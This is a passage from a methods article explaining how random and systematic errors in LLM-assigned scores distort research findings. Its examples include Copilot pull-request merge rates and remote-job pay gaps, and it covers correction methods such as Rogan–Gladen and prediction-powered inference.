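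Omar and colleagues' test needs at least three human labels per item, and about 100 items are often enough. For a single criterion such as scope, that would take 300 labels, slightly fewer than the 320 in Sayagh's first round. If the labellers were developers who assign issues to Copilot, the result would also reflect the judgement of the people Sayagh is advising.

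## How scoring errors change a study's findings

After checking the scores, Sayagh used them to look for issue qualities associated with merged pull requests. For each criterion, he subtracted the merge rate of low-scored issues from that of high-scored ones. Here are some of the gaps, in percentage points.

| Criterion | Gap in merge rate |
|---|---|
| Self-containment | +16.65 |
| Scope | +16.44 |
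| Common task familiarity | +13.10 |
| Expected and edge behaviors | +10.69 |
| Ambiguity avoidance | +8.38 |
| Dependency awareness | −6.91 |
| Context setup | −9.4 |
| Reproduction steps | −11.53 |
| Performance awareness | −33.77 |

The last gap is the largest, but it is based on only 21 high-scored issues. Sayagh's prediction results suggest that developers merged about 58% of all the pull requests, so given the size of the gap, they probably merged about five of those 21. With so few issues, the true gap could be from about −12 to −47 points even if every score were right.

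He also trained models to predict from an issue whether developers would merge the pull request. The best was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It used the LLM's scores on 16 criteria and five general features, such as the issue's length and how many pull requests the project had already merged. Over 100 rounds of training and testing, its median AUC was 72%. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random merged pull request above a random closed one, so guessing gives 50%. A model with only general features reached 68.8%, so the LLM's scores added about three points.

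Scoring errors don't make that 72% wrong, because it describes how well the scores predict merging, whatever they measure. But Sayagh also advises developers to limit the scope of their issues, and this advice makes sense only if a high scope score means a well-scoped issue.

### Random errors shrink a difference

Suppose developers merge a share *G* of the pull requests from truly good issues and a share *B* of those from bad ones. If the scorer's mistakes have nothing to do with merging, the good issues in the low group still merge at rate *G*, and the bad issues in the high group at rate *B*. Each group's merge rate is then a mixture:

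high group = *P*<sub>high</sub> × *G* + (1 − *P*<sub>high</sub>) × *B*

low group = (1 − *P*<sub>low</sub>) × *G* + *P*<sub>low</sub> × *B*

*P* is the precision in each group. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed difference = true difference × (*P*<sub>high</sub> + *P*<sub>low</sub> − 1)

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) traces this result to a 1973 paper by Dennis Aigner. With a precision of 88.75% in both groups, the observed difference is 0.775 times the true one, so the observed 16.44 points for scope would mean a true difference of about 21 points. With Sayagh's first-round precision of 82.5%, the true difference would be about 25 points.

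Both figures use the precision pooled over all criteria. The precision for scope alone could be 100%, 80% or 60%, which would imply true differences of 16, 27 and 82 points respectively. The last is hardly believable, and ten labels are too few to support any correction.

Random errors can turn a positive difference negative only if the two precisions add up to less than 100%, and they can create a difference where none exists only by chance. They therefore do little harm to the claim that well-scoped issues do better, but they can distort a ranking of criteria. The sensitive-task score, on which GPT-5-mini's three runs agreed least, changed the predicted chance of merging by at most one point. Sensitivity may hardly matter, or the scores may have been too noisy to show its effect. Length has an advantage in such a ranking because a program can count words without error.

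### Errors that follow something else

The formula fails if the scorer's mistakes depend on something that also affects merging. Issue length is a likely example. It was the most important feature in Sayagh's model, and the predicted chance of merging fell by up to nine percentage points as issues got longer.

Take 1,000 invented issues. Half are well scoped, and half of each kind are short. Developers merge the pull requests at these rates:

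| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| **Well scoped** | 73% | 53% |
| **Badly scoped** | 70% | 50% |

Good scope adds three points regardless of length. A scorer puts 500 issues in each group and misclassifies 50 in each, so its precision is 90% for both. The next table varies only which issues the scorer misclassifies.

| Mistakes | High group merged | Low group merged | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
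| Random issues | 62.7% | 60.3% | +2.4 |
| Long issues scored too low, short ones too high | 64.7% | 58.3% | +6.4 |
| Short issues scored too low, long ones too high | 60.7% | 62.3% | −1.6 |

A scorer biased against long issues more than doubles the apparent value of good scope, and one biased toward them makes good scope look harmful. Dividing by 0.8, the factor for a precision of 90%, would make both results less accurate, changing +6.4 to +8 and −1.6 to −2.

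In this example, scope and length are unrelated. Real well-scoped issues are probably shorter, which would create a gap in merge rates even with perfect scores. This confounding is a separate problem from scoring error, but comparing only issues of similar length helps with both. Doing so changes the gap in the second and third rows to +2.5.

Sayagh's random forest included length, and a better scope score still raised the predicted chance of merging by up to 13 points, so length is unlikely to explain the whole scope result. But the scores might also depend on something the random forest didn't include, such as how experienced the issue's author sounds.

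### A precise label and a wrong pay gap

Farahat found this kind of error while using 35,618 LinkedIn job postings to estimate how much more remote jobs pay. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, labelled each posting as remote or not. When it labelled a posting remote, the text supported that label about 95% of the time. A researcher who checked only those postings would have concluded that the model's labels were accurate.

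The model missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote. Among remote postings in similar industries and at similar levels, the missed ones paid about 8% more than the ones it found. The model tended to find short postings that announced remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and long postings were for better-paid jobs. The estimated pay gap between remote and other postings was 0.086 on a logarithmic scale, or about 9%. Correcting the estimate with human-checked labels raised it to about 0.14, or 15%.

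Farahat then tested which errors caused the bias, treating the employers' own markings as correct. Those markings give a gap of 0.150. Removing the model's false alarms left the estimate far too low, at 0.077, while removing its misses brought the estimate to 0.153. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose the missed postings at random, the gap was 0.128, so about two-thirds of the bias came from which postings the model missed.

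His general formula adds two terms to the one above, one for misses and one for false alarms. When precision is high in both groups, the weight on the term for misses is roughly the share of good items that the scorer misses. If an LLM misses half of all well-scoped issues, about half of any difference in merge rate between the issues it missed and those it found becomes part of the observed gap. As with recall, high precision in the low group doesn't rule this out when good issues are rare.

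### Checking where the errors fall

Precision is 90% in all three rows of the invented example because it measures how often mistakes occur, not which issues they affect. Pooling across criteria hides even more, since a scorer could favor short issues on scope and long ones on reproduction steps.

Splitting the labels by length would reveal the problem. In the second row, 250 of the 300 short, high-scored issues (83%) are actually well scoped, and so are all 200 of the long ones. If people labelled 40 of each, they would find about seven mistakes among the short issues and none among the long ones. If the mistakes were random, precision would be 90% for both groups.

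Splitting the labels by outcome is a weak test here. Precision in the high group would be 89% for merged pull requests and 92% for closed ones, a difference too small to detect without thousands of labels. It is better to stratify the sample by the suspected cause. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), on LLM labelling of online conversations, similarly recommends a validation sample stratified by the structure of the pattern under study.

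Farahat's audits give some evidence that hiding the outcome from labellers matters. In a few audits, a person first read the postings with the salary visible. Their remote-status labels then tracked pay about three times as steeply as when they read blind, though Farahat calls this difference suggestive, not conclusive.

High overall agreement does not make such a check unnecessary. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated annotators who labelled whether patients had a bad reaction to a drug. The true effect of the drug was 1.0. Labels from an annotator who was right 85% of the time, with random mistakes, gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators were right about 94% of the time but made most of their mistakes in one treatment group. Their labels gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43, both further from 1.0.

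Yang and Wang also rescored children's essays from a randomized trial of literacy lessons, using the trial's rubric and eight LLMs. The measured effect of the lessons was 0.44 with the original human scores and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the LLMs' scores. The LLM that came closest to the human result had a correlation of 0.65 with the human scores, even though the highest correlation among the eight was 0.73.

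The prompt-quality study's rule for choosing a scorer could have a similar effect. Sserunjogi and colleagues report that Verification was the main predictor of whether developers used ChatGPT's code, but they had the model score this criterion when developers had not used the code and people score it when they had. If the model was stricter than people, used code would seem to come from better prompts even if the prompts were no better. The model's Verification scores were only slightly too low on average, so the distortion may be small.

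### Correcting the share of good issues

Researchers may also want to report how many issues are good. If an LLM scores half of them high, the true share is probably not half. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true share = (raw share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

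With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a raw share of 0.5, the corrected share of good issues is 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33. If 333 of 1,000 issues are good, the scorer rates 300 of them high. It also wrongly rates 30% of the other 667 high, which adds 200. The total is 500, which matches the raw share of 0.5.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. For a scorer like this one, Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labelled examples give a 95% interval narrower than 0.1. But their estimate is for a raw share of 0.3, which corrects to exactly zero, so the interval can extend only upward. By their formula, the same 200 labels would give an interval about 0.21 wide around the 0.33, and narrowing it to 0.1 would take roughly 900 labels.

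Labelling 200 random issues by hand and ignoring the LLM would give a narrower interval, about 0.13 wide, than correcting the LLM's scores. Lee and colleagues compared these two approaches for seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven was accurate enough for the correction to work better than human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85% for the correction to work better.

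A sample drawn by the model's own label doesn't provide sensitivity and specificity directly. It provides the two precisions, which lead to the true share by a simpler route:

true share = *P*<sub>high</sub> × share scored high + (1 − *P*<sub>low</sub>) × share scored low

In the example, 300 of the 500 high-scored issues are good (60%), and so are 33 of the 500 low-scored ones (7%). Half of 60% plus half of 7% is again 33%. This calculation doesn't divide by a small number, so its result is more stable. But researchers can't safely reuse the precisions for another collection. If only 10% of the issues in a second project were good, the same scorer's precision for the high group would be 25%, not 60%. Sensitivity and specificity would stay the same if the scorer treated good and bad issues the same way in both projects. The labels also have to come from free sorting, since a forced split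 doesn't measure either precision properly.

### Prediction-powered inference

A newer approach, prediction-powered inference, can correct the gap in merge rates itself. Researchers first calculate the gap from the LLM's scores on all the issues. They then have people label a random sample and calculate the gap in that sample from both the human labels and the LLM's scores. They subtract the sample's LLM gap from its human gap and add the result to the first estimate. If the LLM's gap is 6.4 points across all issues and 6.2 in the sample, and the human gap in the sample is 3.1, the corrected gap is 6.4 + (3.1 − 6.2) = 3.3 points. This method doesn't assume that the LLM's mistakes are random, because the sample includes each issue's outcome and so captures any link between mistakes and merging.

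Farahat corrected his pay gap estimate with a version of this method, using 650 postings that a person and a language model had read without seeing the salary. The sample doesn't have to be evenly spread. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) explains that design-based supervised learning, a related method, requires only that researchers know each item's chance of selection and that every item's chance is above zero. A random draw from the high-scored and low-scored groups would qualify. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) includes tutorials for software that does both corrections.

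Correcting a finding for the LLM's scoring errors takes many human labels. If Sayagh had used all 320 labels on scope, the human labels alone would have given the gap a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Adding the LLM's scores for the other issues would have cut it to roughly 8, assuming the scorer was wrong on 11% of them. Scoring more issues with the LLM wouldn't help much, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample. Researchers can use that sample a little more efficiently if they keep the LLM's probability for each label instead of only its final choice, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026). *Large Language Model Hacking* warns that such corrections mainly reduce the risk of finding an effect that isn't there, and can still leave researchers unable to detect a real one.

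### When a correction makes things worse

Fiedler warned in May 2026 that correcting a weak judge's results can be worse than leaving them alone. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When *J* is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the raw share becomes an error of ten points in the corrected share.

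He also warned against measuring a judge's error rates on one group and applying them to another. In his main example, LLM judges assessed how two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoned about biology questions. One judge, Mistral Large, marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 75% of Gemma's. Its *J* was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Points | 95% interval |
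|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17 to −8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 | −49 to −19 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −64 to +53 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | +14.9 | +6 to +24 |

The uncorrected estimate already pointed in the wrong direction, and the shared correction more than doubled its error, with an interval that did not reflect this error. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. Only the prediction-powered method, PPI++, got the direction right, and it still overstated the lead. PPI++ gives the LLM's labels less weight when they are less informative, so with a very weak judge it relies on the human labels.

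Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each group and the difference in *J* between groups, with intervals. A large difference is a reason not to share error rates, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On math questions, Gemma's true lead over the other model was 0.3 points. The judges' *J* values were moderate or better and didn't differ significantly between the models. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and neither interval included zero.

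For GitHub issues, the groups could be short and long issues, or issues whose pull requests were merged and issues whose pull requests were closed without merging. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating a judge's error rates separately for short and long texts, correcting within each group and then combining the results. To do this for scope scores, a study would need to label issues with good and bad scope at both lengths, with enough in each of the four sets to estimate an error rate.
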